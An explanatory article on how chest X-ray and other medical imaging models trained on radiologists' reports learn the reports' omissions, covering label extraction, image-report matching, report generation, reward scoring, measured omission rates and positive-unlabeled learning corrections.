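# How AI models trained on clinicians' reports inherit the writers' habits and omissions

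## How clinicians' reports become training signals

AI models for medical imaging take an image, such as a chest X-ray, and return either a probability for each finding on a list or a written description. To train one, developers need a supervision signal, meaning information about which output is right for each image. Annotating hundreds of thousands of images by hand is expensive, so developers commonly take the signal from reports that hospitals already have, written by radiologists (doctors who interpret medical images) during ordinary care. The radiologists wrote these reports for colleagues, and the training data includes their writing habits along with their expertise.

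The full summary of one report from Stanford Hospital reads: "pulmonary vascular congestion. left lower lobe opacity compatible with atelectasis and/or consolidation." The blood vessels of the lungs were too full, and a pale area low in the left lung could have been collapsed tissue (atelectasis) or air spaces filled with fluid (consolidation). The patient also had an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), which the writer mentioned in the body of the report but left out of the summary. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) uses the case to explain a disagreement between labels. Radiologists who looked at the image marked cardiomegaly as present, but a radiologist who labeled the case from the summary alone marked it as absent.

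A model trained on this X-ray may learn the same wrong answer, depending on how its developers use the report. They can extract labels from the report, train the model to match it with the image, have the model imitate it, or score the model's own reports against it. All four methods are in use in 2025 and 2026, often together.

### The parts of a report

Radiologists write reports in response to requests from referring clinicians. In its *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, the American College of Radiology asks those clinicians to send the patient's relevant signs and symptoms, and suggests adding a specific question. The radiologist should answer that question and compare the new image with earlier ones if they exist. *How to Read Your Chest X-ray Report*, a patient guide on RadiologyInfo, gives a typical reason for an exam: a 64-year-old man with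 a history of lung cancer has a new cough that will not go away. The radiologist may add details from the patient's chart. The report therefore draws on information that isn't in the image, and its reader usually knows the patient.

The radiologist's interpretation is in two sections, the Findings and the Impression. The Findings describe the chest area by area, including the lungs, heart, bones, and any tubes or lines. The Impression gives the most important findings, with possible causes and recommended follow-up, and doctors rely on it most for decisions. The guide says that when the Findings skip an area, it usually means the radiologist "looked but did not find any problems to tell your doctor". The radiologist may still have seen something there and judged it not worth telling. Such a finding, visible in the image but missing from the report, is an omission.

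### Labels extracted from the text

The simplest method turns each report into a row of report labels, which are labels for the image taken from the text. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) does this for 14 observations. Its program searches the Impression for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled, then applies grammatical rules to decide whether the writer affirmed, doubted or denied each finding. Some rules for doubt run before the rules for denial, so that "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall) counts as doubt.

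The program then merges all mentions of each observation into one of four outputs. The right-hand column below shows the outputs for a sample report. Its writer described a net-like pattern in the lungs that could mean infection or scarring, ruled out consolidation and any fluid or air around the lungs, and noted old rib fractures.

| Output | When the labeler assigns it | In the sample report |
|---|---|---|
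| Positive | At least one mention affirms the finding | Lung opacity, fracture |
| Uncertain | No mention affirms it, at least one expresses doubt | Pneumonia |
| Negative | The only mentions are denials | Consolidation, pneumothorax, pleural effusion, enlarged cardiomediastinum |
| Blank | No mention | The other seven, among them cardiomegaly and edema |

An unmentioned finding is therefore left blank. But Irvin and colleagues trained their image models on labels with only three values (positive, negative and uncertain), and they counted the blanks as negative. The usual training penalty for a negative label is $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the finding. In the Stanford example, a model that detects the enlarged heart and gives cardiomegaly a probability of 90 percent incurs a penalty of 2.30, compared with 0.11 for a model that gives it 10 percent.

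Four measures recur in this literature:

- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true cases that a model or label marks as such.
- Precision is the share of marked cases that are true.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PS/(P+S)$, with $P$ for precision and $S$ for sensitivity. It is high only when both are high.
- The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible cut-off. The area under it (AUC) is the probability that a model scores a random true case above a random case without the condition: 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect.

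Irvin and colleagues tried five ways of handling the uncertain label. The choice mattered for atelectasis, where counting uncertain labels as positive gave an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.811 when they were counted as negative. They did not compare ways of handling blank labels, which are far more common.

Their dataset, also called CheXpert, is one of three public collections used in much of this research. In *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) released an earlier one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with labels for eight diseases. They then added six more to make ChestX-ray14. MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital, is the largest of the three. Because it includes the reports themselves, it is a main choice for training models that write reports, according to the review *Automated Radiology Report Generation* (2024).

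| Dataset | Hospital and years | Images | Patients | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 30,805 | Text mining of Findings and Impression |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, 2002–2017 | 224,316 | 65,240 | CheXpert labeler on the Impression |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, 2011–2016 | 377,110 | 65,379 | CheXpert labeler and a similar tool, on the Impression or, failing that, the Findings |

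ChestX-ray14 labels each finding only as one or zero. Wang and colleagues' software discards both denials and doubtful mentions, so a zero can mean that the radiologist ruled the disease out, was unsure about it, or didn't mention it. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) reports separate counts for MIMIC-CXR. The software used there found that radiologists affirmed atelectasis in 45,088 studies, denied it in only 937, and didn't mention it in more than 160,000. It found 42,335 explicit denials of pneumothorax, which can need urgent treatment. How much a model can learn from a missing mention therefore depends on the finding.

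CheXpert also includes a small set of image labels, which radiologists assigned by looking at the images without the reports. Three radiologists labeled 200 studies for validation, and five labeled 500 for testing.

Large language models now do much of the same work as the rule-based labelers. *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies* (Abdullah and Kim, 2025) compared a small language model with two older programs on 687 reports that radiologists had labeled by hand. The language model reached an average F1 of 0.901, against 0.886 for the CheXpert labeler and 0.905 for CheXbert, a neural network trained partly on the CheXpert labeler's output. In *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025), German researchers had GPT-4o label reports on X-rays of the arm and hand, then trained an image classifier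 on the labels, 98.6 percent of which were correct. The lists of findings have also grown, to 76 for the labeler in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) and about 150 in *Med-AR* (Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues, 2026).

These scores measure how well software reads text. Even software that read the Stanford summary perfectly would find no enlarged heart in it. Some newer pipelines drop a distinction that the 2019 rules kept. Prabhu and colleagues asked their language model to label findings as present or absent, with no separate label for findings the report did not mention. They compared seven language models on 1,000 reports and found strong agreement (mean kappa 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but they caution that the models may share errors and that the labels are not validated against the images.

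### Matching images with reports

Labels discard most of what a radiologist wrote. A vision-language model, which learns from images paired with text, can use the wording itself. In the most common version, developers take a batch of, say, 128 X-rays and their 128 reports. One network turns each image into a list of numbers and another does the same for each report. Training then raises the similarity between an image and its own report and lowers its similarity to the other 127. With $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ to report $j$, the penalty for image $i$ is

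$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}.$$

The benchmark study *From Adults to Children* (2026) lists BioViL, CheXzero and CXR-CLIP among the chest X-ray models that learned from images paired with reports. Other models, such as RAD-DINO, learn from images alone.

A finding left out of a report still affects training, even though nobody labels it as absent. Suppose the Stanford X-ray shares a batch with another patient's report that mentions cardiomegaly, or an enlarged heart. Both patients have the condition, but the training target treats the second report as a mismatch for the X-ray, so training pushes the image away from the word "cardiomegaly". If the Stanford summary had mentioned the enlarged heart, training on that summary would have pulled the image toward the term.

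*Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (Gao, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows that false mismatches do damage on a large scale, because many statements ("no pleural effusion") are true of many patients at once. When a standard model was trained on 60,000 image-report pairs from MIMIC-CXR, its mean AUC over 14 labels rose to 0.661 and then fell to 0.601, even as the training penalty kept falling. The paper explains that if $m$ reports in a batch are equally true of an image, a model that relies on clinical facts alone cannot push the penalty below $\log m$. To go lower, it has to tell the paired report from the others by wording, markers at the edge of the film or visible devices. The model's accuracy in locating cardiomegaly also dropped, from 0.394 at the peak to 0.213 at the end of training, as its focus drifted from the heart to markers and devices.

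The correction counts any text as a match if its statements agree with the image, and does not treat unmentioned findings as contradictions. When single sentences replaced whole reports, AUC reached 0.816 and stayed there. Part of that gain may be due to the correction and the test labels both using CheXpert's categories; with a different set of categories, AUC was 0.758. The software infers the facts about each image from that image's own report, so it misses any finding the radiologist left out.

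Matching images with reports may also make a model worse at capturing information that reports seldom contain. In *When are radiology reports useful for training medical image classifiers?*, Bergström, Yue and Johansson trained simple classifiers on top of seven existing image models. Two models that had learned by matching chest X-rays with reports did best at predicting diagnoses extracted from reports, at least when there were few training examples. They were worse at predicting the patient's age group from X-rays in the same collection than most models that had learned from images alone. The models also differ in design and training data, so matching may not explain the whole difference. A model that used reports without forcing images and text to align did well on both tasks.

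### Imitating whole reports

Models that write reports learn mainly by imitation. The model receives the image and the clinician's text up to some point, and training raises the probability it gives to the clinician's next word. For a report with words $t_1, \dots, t_T$ and image $x$, the penalty is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{T} \log p(t_k \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}).$$

*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes this as historically the main way to train report-writing models, and lists Flamingo-CXR, LLaVA-Rad and MedGemma as current examples.

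The Stanford radiologist's summary ended with "consolidation". Training on that summary makes a model more likely to stop at that point and less likely to go on to mention the heart. Over many reports, the model that best imitates clinicians will mention cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) about as often as they did for similar images. That rate depends on how many of the patients had cardiomegaly and on the mention probability, the chance that a clinician writes down a finding that is present.

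Some developers rewrite the reports before training, which can add statements the radiologist never made. Prabhu and colleagues, at the Indian company Qure.ai, used the language model Qwen3 to rearrange reports for 1.4 million chest X-rays into a template with 15 anatomical headings. They instructed Qwen3 to write that an abnormality was absent if the report did not mention it. They acknowledge that this "conflates non-mention with explicit absence". The imaging model then learns to reproduce these added statements.

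### Rewards for agreeing with the clinician

Kobayashi and colleagues describe the prevailing method today as imitation followed by reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model writes its own reports, software scores each one against the clinician's report for the same image, and training makes high-scoring reports more likely. GRPO, a popular algorithm, has the model write several reports per image and favors those that score above the group's average. The overview of methods in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) shows that much of the research has gone into designing the score.

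*Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the usual metrics for comparing a generated report with a clinician's. CheXbert F1 compares the labels that CheXbert extracts from each report. RadGraph F1 compares the clinical entities and the relations between them. RadCliQ combines several such scores to match radiologists' judgments more closely, and GREEN uses a language model to list clinically significant errors.

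A model can earn a lower reward for correctly reporting a finding that the clinician omitted. Suppose an X-ray shows atelectasis, consolidation and an enlarged heart, but the clinician's report mentions only the first two, and the labeler marks those as positive. A generated report with exactly those two findings gets an F1 of 1. A generated report that adds the enlarged heart describes the X-ray better, but while its sensitivity is still 1, its precision is only two thirds, which lowers its F1 to 0.8 and reduces the reward.

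Refining the score does not necessarily correct for omissions in the reports. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) uses a reward that gives extra weight to observations that are rare in the data. This strengthens the signal from the few reports that contain such a finding, but it cannot restore one that a particular radiologist left out. Two other recent systems, UniRG and VALOR, add rewards based on the image. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that even perfect visual grounding would not remove the bottleneck as long as the clinician's report serves as the reference.

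## What radiologists leave out of their reports

Researchers measure omissions by comparing labels based on X-rays or scans with labels based on the reports for the same images. If a finding is labeled positive from the image but negative from the report, the radiologist may have left it out. But the radiologist may also have judged the image differently, or the labelers may have followed different rules, so the raw counts of these mismatches need checking.

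### Comparing report labels with image labels

*Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (Olatunji, Yao and colleagues, 2019) compared labels for 1,000 chest X-ray studies, most of which had at least one abnormal finding in the report. One group of radiologists labeled the images and another labeled the reports. Both looked for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), consolidation, foreign bodies or medical devices, and abnormality of any kind. The image readers found 121 enlarged hearts, and the report readers marked about 13 of those, a sensitivity of 0.11. Sensitivity for foreign bodies or devices was 0.43. The report readers labeled 239 reports normal although the image readers had found an abnormality.

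There were also 194 cases in which the report readers marked an abnormality and the image readers saw none, and consolidation was more common in the reports (257 cases) than in the images (143). The cardiomegaly figure is open to doubt. When Olatunji and colleagues ran the CheXpert labeler on the same reports, it marked cardiomegaly in 240 of them, while the radiologists who read them marked it in 37. They count the extra cases as software errors. Most of them probably are, but a gap that wide could also mean that the report readers used a strict definition, which would make the reports seem to mention an enlarged heart less often than they did.

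Jain and colleagues compared report labels with image labels for the 500 CheXpert test studies. The image labels were the majority vote of five radiologists, and the report labels came from one radiologist who read only the Impression. Blank labels counted as negative. The average F1 over eight labels was 0.47 if every uncertain report label counted as wrong, and 0.56 if every one counted as right. The report labels missed 101 of 151 enlarged hearts, and 15 reports mentioned an enlarged heart that the image readers did not see. The report labels missed only 11 of 104 pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs), but 65 reports mentioned one that the image readers did not see, often because the writer knew about it from earlier images.

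Some of this disagreement comes from the labeling instructions. Cardiomegaly falls under a broader label, enlarged cardiomediastinum, which covers the heart and the central part of the chest around it. The report reader had to mark the specific finding and leave the broader label blank, while the image readers marked both. Jain and colleagues suggest that this rule produced the largest disagreement in their study, 223 cases in which enlarged cardiomediastinum was positive on the image and negative in the report.

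Their own counts show that the rule cannot explain most of those cases. It applied only when the report reader marked cardiomegaly as present, which happened in at most 65 reports (the 50 enlarged hearts that the report labels included, plus the 15 that the image readers did not see). In many of the other cases the writer probably didn't mention the heart at all, so one omission counts against both labels. Lung opacity is another broad label, with 100 cases. Without the two broad labels, the average F1 of the remaining six is still only 0.50 to 0.60.

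Kobayashi and colleagues showed radiologists 332 X-rays from CheXpert, together with clinical notes. Four radiologists enrolled, and the analysis used only the two who had contributed more than five annotations. A finding counted as mentioned if the original report named it in either the Findings or the Impression. The original reports did not mention 16 of 142 pleural effusions (11.3 percent), 21 of 55 cases of atelectasis (38.2 percent) and 14 of 32 enlarged hearts (43.8 percent).

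These rates are rough. With only 32 enlarged hearts, the 95 percent confidence interval for cardiomegaly runs from about 28 to 61 percent. Kobayashi and colleagues also counted a finding as present if either radiologist marked it as definitely or probably present, so doubtful cases were included. A similar rule produced many apparent misses in *Interpretation of Thoracic Radiography Shows Large Discrepancies* (2021), where doctors read emergency chest X-rays for a set list of conditions. For effusion, pneumonia and pneumothorax, the radiology residents as a group missed roughly 20 to 30 percent of the cases that at least one fully qualified radiologist had marked. The residents were checking a list rather than choosing what to tell a colleague, so some of the omissions that Kobayashi and colleagues counted are probably ordinary disagreement between readers.

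Kobayashi and colleagues chose X-rays partly by what radiologists wrote about effusion in the reports, so the 11.3 percent depends on that mix and is not an estimate for all of CheXpert.

They also report a hidden positive rate, which is easy to confuse with the omission rate. Among reports that don't mention a finding, it is the share whose images show it. For cardiomegaly it was 14 of 195, or 7.2 percent. This rate was low even though radiologists left out nearly half of the enlarged hearts, because most patients in the sample didn't have one. Radiologists omitted few effusions, but 19.8 percent of the reports that didn't mention an effusion came with an image that showed one.

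Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, had two consultant radiologists label 650 X-rays from Cambridge University Hospitals and, separately, the matching reports. A senior radiologist settled disagreements about the images. Of the 794 positive image labels across 12 findings, 469 (59 percent) had a negative report label. Of the 618 positive report labels, 245 (40 percent) had a negative image label.

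The same study gives reason to be careful with image labels. The two radiologists agreed closely about the reports, with a kappa between 0.80 and 0.94 for the four most common findings. On the images, their kappa was 0.67 for pleural effusion and only 0.15 for atelectasis, which is barely better than chance, so another radiologist might not have seen many of the cases of atelectasis that the reports "missed". The high agreement about reports doesn't make report labels more accurate, because two people who read a report that omits a finding will both mark that finding as unmentioned.

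The table shows how often the report labels missed a finding that was present on the image. It includes only findings that more than one of these studies measured.

| Study | What counted as present on the image | Cardiomegaly | Atelectasis | Pleural effusion | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olatunji and colleagues | Label from a group of radiologists | 89% | – | – | 57% |
| Jain and colleagues | Majority of five radiologists | 67% | 49% | 11% | 20% |
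| Kobayashi and colleagues | Either of two radiologists | 44% | 38% | 11% | – |
| Fytas and colleagues | Two radiologists, with a third settling disagreements | – | 75% | – | – |

Omission rates for a single finding differ widely between studies, partly because the studies were designed differently. For example, Jain's report reader saw only the Impression, which would raise the omission rate for cardiomegaly above Kobayashi's. Both studies used Stanford reports, and in both, radiologists mentioned most effusions but left out a large share of enlarged hearts.

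Errors by labeling software add to these gaps. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked the public labels of 120 images from MIMIC-CXR, and at least one disagreed with the label for 71. In 61 of those cases, the original report supported the radiologist who disagreed. The software had extracted the wrong label from a correct report, so better software would fix these labels.

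Brain scans gave a more favorable result, at least for coarse labels. In *Labelling imaging datasets on the basis of neuroradiology reports*, Wood, Kafiabadi and colleagues (2020) compared report labels with image labels for 500 MRI examinations at King's College Hospital in London. For the 250 examinations they labeled as normal or abnormal, report labels had a sensitivity of 98.7 percent. For the other 250, they used 12 narrower categories. Sensitivity was 97.9 percent for masses such as tumors and 94.4 percent for acute stroke, but 70 percent for hydrocephalus (a build-up of fluid in the brain), 69.2 percent for bleeding and 60 percent for abnormalities outside the brain. In most of the missed cases, the writer had not mentioned the category.

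On the same question of whether a scan is normal or abnormal, Olatunji and colleagues found a sensitivity of only 0.67 for chest X-rays. The definition of "abnormal" probably accounts for much of the difference. Wood and colleagues spent six months listing clinically relevant abnormalities, based on whether a finding would call for intervention, and applied the list to both images and reports. Olatunji's image readers also marked devices and ordinary age-related wear of the spine. Reports will contain most abnormalities if researchers count only findings that a radiologist would want to act on.

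*Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026) shows the same split between findings in knee MRI. Report labels matched expert image labels almost perfectly for the anterior cruciate ligament, with a score of 0.996 out of 1. But of 35 knees in which the experts saw excess fluid, 13 had a report stating that there was none, perhaps because the writer considered the amount normal. A training method that treats only unmentioned findings as unknown would still learn from those 13 wrong labels.

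### Why radiologists leave findings out

Olatunji and colleagues attribute "the overwhelming majority" of disagreements to findings that called for no action, based on two radiologists' review of selected cases. Neither they nor Jain and colleagues counted how often each cause applied, so the relative importance of the causes below is uncertain, though they are well illustrated.

Radiologists leave out some findings that need no action. The chest X-rays in Olatunji's study showed surgical staples, catheters, curved spines, calcium deposits and arthritis, which are of little use to a doctor who asked about pneumonia. The image readers marked them anyway, because a model needs consistent labels. Wood and colleagues report that in follow-up scans after brain tumor surgery, radiologists invariably comment on whether the tumor has come back, but may leave out white matter changes caused by earlier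 radiotherapy.

The relevance of a finding depends on who requested the scan. If a neurologist refers a patient with new dementia, the radiologist may describe even slight shrinkage of the brain. If a neurosurgeon refers a patient with an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), the radiologist may not look at brain volume as closely. The labels taken from their reports can then differ even if both patients have the same degree of shrinkage.

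**Unchanged findings.** Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Information Disparities across Modalities in Mortality Prediction*, had a radiologist compare 40 chest X-rays of intensive care patients with their reports. The reports described many of the effusions, areas of atelectasis and cases of emphysema (damaged air sacs) only as "stable findings". A clinician can look up the earlier report to learn what is stable, but a labeler that processes one report at a time can't identify these findings.

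**Intensive care films.** Patients in intensive care often have repeated X-rays, sometimes to check the position of a tube. Radiologists don't consistently describe an enlarged heart in these patients unless there is a significant change. Jain and colleagues give the example of a report that describes a slightly hazy area at the base of the left lung but doesn't mention the enlarged heart. Their radiologist explained that an enlarged heart was not clinically relevant for such patients.

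This habit may also show up in the statistics. When the report label for atelectasis was positive, the odds that the image showed a medical device were 0.28 times as high as when it wasn't, after adjustment for the other report labels. Jain and colleagues suggest that many patients with devices are in intensive care, where commenting on atelectasis isn't useful. If so, the chance that a radiologist mentions a finding depends on the patient's ward as well as on the finding itself. Real differences between the patients could also contribute to the association.

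**Findings named in only one section.** A colleague who read the Findings of the Stanford report would have learned of the enlarged heart. To measure how much the choice of section matters, Fytas and colleagues labeled the Findings and the Impression separately for 735 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The two sets of labels agreed poorly, with an average kappa of 0.31. Developers can avoid this kind of omission by using both sections.

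**Borderline cases.** One radiologist may call a heart slightly enlarged while another calls it normal. In Olatunji's review, report writers tended to mention a borderline heart with caveats, while image readers tended to ignore it. Reports can therefore include borderline findings that image readers leave out, as well as the reverse. In one of Jain's examples, the writer mentioned a "possible small right pleural effusion" that the image readers had marked as absent, and a later reviewer judged it borderline.

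Radiologists also overlook things. In another of Jain's examples, a reviewer concluded that the writer had missed an effusion. Wood and colleagues mention a known pattern called satisfaction of search, in which a radiologist who has found one or two abnormalities looks less carefully for others. Such an error looks the same in the report as a deliberate omission.

*Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* gives a measure of how often radiologists miss something they are looking for. Two specialists in bone and joint imaging reviewed 1,006 reports on injured limbs, and by their judgment the original reports had caught 86 percent of the fractures. The specialists could see the reports, which may have made them more likely to agree. Even so, the result suggests that error alone is unlikely to explain why chest radiologists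 left out 44 to 89 percent of enlarged hearts.

### The case for selective reports

Many radiologists would say that most of these omissions are good practice. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025) ask writers to leave out irrelevant incidental findings because they can "detract from the impact of the report and generate unnecessary additional tests". The standards also call for a short conclusion that answers the clinical question and suits the doctor who asked it. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people ordinarily talk this way too, giving listeners as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires and no more.

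Professional bodies disagree about what a report can leave out. *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports* (Farmer, Bourne and colleagues, 2020) reviewed six guidelines from around the world. All six treat the referring doctor as the main reader, but only three recommend reporting normal findings. The European guideline recommends a "comprehensive description of all abnormalities" but warns against long descriptions of little use to the referrer. A model trained on reports from several countries may therefore learn from several conventions at once.

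If radiologists choose well, they should omit mainly what matters least. The best evidence that they do comes from a 2023 study by Plesner, Müller and colleagues. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* compared clinical reports with a reference standard for 1,529 patients. The reports identified 72.3 percent of all abnormal X-rays, but 93.5 percent of those with a critical abnormality. By subtraction, they identified 221 of the 481 abnormal X-rays that were not critical, or 46 percent.

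Radiologists do not always choose well what to leave out. *Deep learning-driven incidental detection of vertebral fractures in cancer patients* reports on 436 patients with spinal fractures that software had flagged on CT scans and two expert radiologists had confirmed. The original reports omitted the fractures of 364 of these patients. Most fractures were mild or moderate, but radiologists had left out 10 of the 30 severe ones. Two specialists judged that nine of those 10 would have warranted vertebroplasty, a procedure that stabilizes a broken vertebra with cement.

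*Incidental findings during lung low-dose computed tomography cancer screening* covers a program in Australia and Canada where radiologists mentioned such findings more often. Their reports left out vertebral fractures in 43 of the 155 patients who had them, a much smaller share than among the cancer patients. They left out calcium in the arteries of the heart in only 32 of 705 cases, although 14 of those 32 were moderate to severe. The two studies differ in their patients and methods of detection, so the screening program may not be the reason for the better reporting.

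A finding that a doctor can safely ignore today may still carry information about the patient. Kim and colleagues trained a model to predict which intensive care patients would die within 30 days of discharge. Using summaries of the discharge notes alone, it reached an AUC of 0.816. Adding the radiology report lowered this to 0.804, while adding the X-ray raised it to 0.843. The X-ray still helped when the notes also gave the patient's age and race. The model could use anything in the image, so the gain can't be attributed to particular omitted findings. However, the radiologist who reviewed the 40 pairs found unreported signs with prognostic value, including emphysema and severe cardiomegaly.

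## When an unmentioned finding is counted as absent

Radiologists leave many enlarged hearts out of their reports, and most training methods count an unmentioned finding as absent. A short formula describes what a model learns from such labels. It also shows which errors developers can correct afterwards and which require more information.

### What a model learns from mentions

For an X-ray $x$, let $Y=1$ if the heart is enlarged and $Y=0$ if it isn't. Let $S=1$ if the report mentions an enlarged heart and $S=0$ if it doesn't. The mention probability is $e(x) = P(S=1 \mid Y=1, x)$, the chance that the radiologist writes down an enlarged heart that is there. A report can mention an enlarged heart correctly or by mistake, so

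$$P(S=1 \mid x) = e(x)\,P(Y=1 \mid x) + P(S=1 \mid Y=0, x)\,P(Y=0 \mid x).$$

If radiologists never mention an enlarged heart that isn't there, the second term is zero, which leaves

$$P(S=1 \mid x) = e(x)\,P(Y=1 \mid x).$$

A model that counts unmentioned findings as absent learns the left-hand side, the probability of a mention. Suppose reports on X-rays like this one mention an enlarged heart with probability $q$. If the model assigns the finding probability $p$, the expected training penalty is $-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p=q$. With enough data, the model's score is therefore $q$, which equals the probability of an enlarged heart only if $e(x)=1$.

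The formula covers oversights as well as deliberate omissions. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) gives the example of doctors who test patients for a disease but may store only the positive results. In that example, $e(x)$ is the chance of testing a sick patient multiplied by the chance of storing the result. For an X-ray, it is the chance of noticing the enlarged heart multiplied by the chance of mentioning it.

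The assumption of no false mentions is reasonable for some findings and poor for others. In the comparison by Jain and colleagues, the report labels missed many more enlarged hearts than they falsely added. For pleural effusion, they falsely added more than they missed, so a correction for omissions alone would not address the larger source of error.

The harm done by the factor $e(x)$ depends on whether it varies. If it is the same number $c$ for every X-ray, say 0.6, then an X-ray that certainly shows an enlarged heart scores 0.6, and one with an even chance of showing it scores 0.3. The scores stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. In their survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2018) note that dividing every score by $c$ recovers the true probabilities. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 would lead to the same decisions.

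The order can also stay correct when $e(x)$ varies. Bekker and Davis discuss the case in which $e(x)$ rises with $P(Y=1 \mid x)$, as it would if radiologists mentioned obvious cases more often than borderline ones and nothing else affected whether they mentioned a finding. The product of the two then rises with $P(Y=1 \mid x)$ too, and only the scores are wrong. But the chance of a mention also depends on other things, such as the patient's ward.

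### An example with 200 X-rays

Suppose 200 X-rays clearly show an enlarged heart. Half come from intensive care, where radiologists mention it 30 percent of the time, and half from outpatients, where they mention it 90 percent of the time. The numbers are invented, but the lower rate in intensive care matches the habit that Jain's radiologist described.

| Group | Enlarged hearts | Mentioned | Score of a model that learns mention perfectly | Result at a cut-off of 0.5 |
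|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 100 | 30 | 0.3 | All missed |
| Outpatients | 100 | 90 | 0.9 | All found |

The model misses every intensive care case, although the enlarged hearts are equally clear in both groups. A test that used labels from the same reports would count 70 of those 100 misses as correct.

The ranking is also wrong. An outpatient with a 50% chance of an enlarged heart scores 0.45, higher than an intensive care patient who certainly has one. Lowering the cut-off to just under 0.3 would catch the intensive care cases, but it would also flag outpatients with a one-in-three chance.

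More data of the same kind does not help. Increasing the sample from 100 intensive care X-rays to a million reduces the standard error of the estimated mention rate from about 4.6 percentage points to about 0.05, but the estimate still centers on 30 percent.

A model that is better at telling images apart can even miss more enlarged hearts. The example assumes that the model can distinguish the two groups, which is plausible because intensive care patients often have visible tubes and lines. A model that couldn't distinguish them would give all 200 X-rays the average score of 0.6 (120 mentions in 200 reports) and find every enlarged heart.

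### Positive-unlabeled learning

Positive-unlabeled learning, a term from the early 2000s, treats a mentioned finding as present and an unmentioned one as unknown. Medical records are a standard example because they list the diseases doctors have diagnosed but seldom the ones a patient doesn't have.

Treating unmentioned cases as unknown does not by itself reveal which of them are positive. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, explain that if any case can have any mention probability, no one can tell from the data whether a finding is rare or just rarely mentioned. A score of 0.3 could mean that an enlarged heart is certain but seldom mentioned, or that there is a 30 percent chance of an enlarged heart that radiologists would always mention.

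Most methods therefore assume that omissions are random among true cases. The mention probability is then a constant $c$, and the mentioned cases are a fair sample of all true cases. The methods also need $\alpha$, the share of all X-rays that show the finding, and $c = P(S=1)/\alpha$. If the 200 enlarged hearts belong to a set of 1,000 X-rays, and the other 800 hearts are clearly normal, $\alpha$ is 0.2. Reports mention an enlarged heart in 12 percent of the set, so $c$ is $0.12/0.2 = 0.6$.

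With $\alpha$ known, developers can correct the training loss. If every label were right, the loss would be

$$R = \alpha R_p^+ + (1-\alpha) R_n^-,$$

where $R_p^+$ is the average penalty for counting true cases as present and $R_n^-$ is the average penalty for counting normal hearts as absent. Nobody can compute $R_n^-$ from the reports, because the unmentioned cases are a mixture. But the average penalty for counting *all* X-rays as absent, $R_X^-$, is easy to compute, and it consists of the same two groups: $R_X^- = \alpha R_p^- + (1-\alpha) R_n^-$. Solving for the last term and substituting it gives

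$$R = \alpha R_p^+ - \alpha R_p^- + R_X^-.$$

The three terms do the following:

- $\alpha R_p^+$ rewards the model for high scores on true cases. The mentioned cases stand in for all true cases, and $\alpha$ gives them the weight that all true cases would have.
- $R_X^-$ rewards low scores on every X-ray, whether or not the report mentions the finding. This wrongly includes the true cases.
- $-\alpha R_p^-$ takes the true cases back out of $R_X^-$, again with the mentioned cases standing in for all of them.

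The correction is exact on average if omissions are random. If they aren't, the mentioned cases are poor stand-ins. In the example, 120 mentioned cases represent 200 true ones, so each counts one and two-thirds times. The 30 from intensive care count as 50 and the 90 from outpatients count as 150. For the intensive care cases, the loss then contains 50 counted as present and $100-50=50$ counted as absent, and the best score is 0.5. That is better than 0.3, but the right answer is 1. (Dividing 0.3 by the average mention rate of 0.6 gives the same result.)

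If developers know the mention probability $e(x)$ for each group, they can correct for the omissions. Bekker and colleagues weight each mentioned case by $1/e(x)$, so the 30 mentions from intensive care count as $30/0.3=100$ cases and the 90 from outpatients as $90/0.9=100$, the correct number for each group. To balance the extra weight, each mentioned case also enters the loss as an absent case with the negative weight $1-1/e(x)$.

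The mention probability also determines how strongly a missing mention suggests that a finding is absent. Suppose the image alone suggests an even chance of an enlarged heart, and the report doesn't mention one. By Bekker and colleagues' formula, the chance falls to 9 percent for an outpatient but only to 41 percent for a patient in intensive care. Counting the finding as absent in both cases treats both chances as zero.

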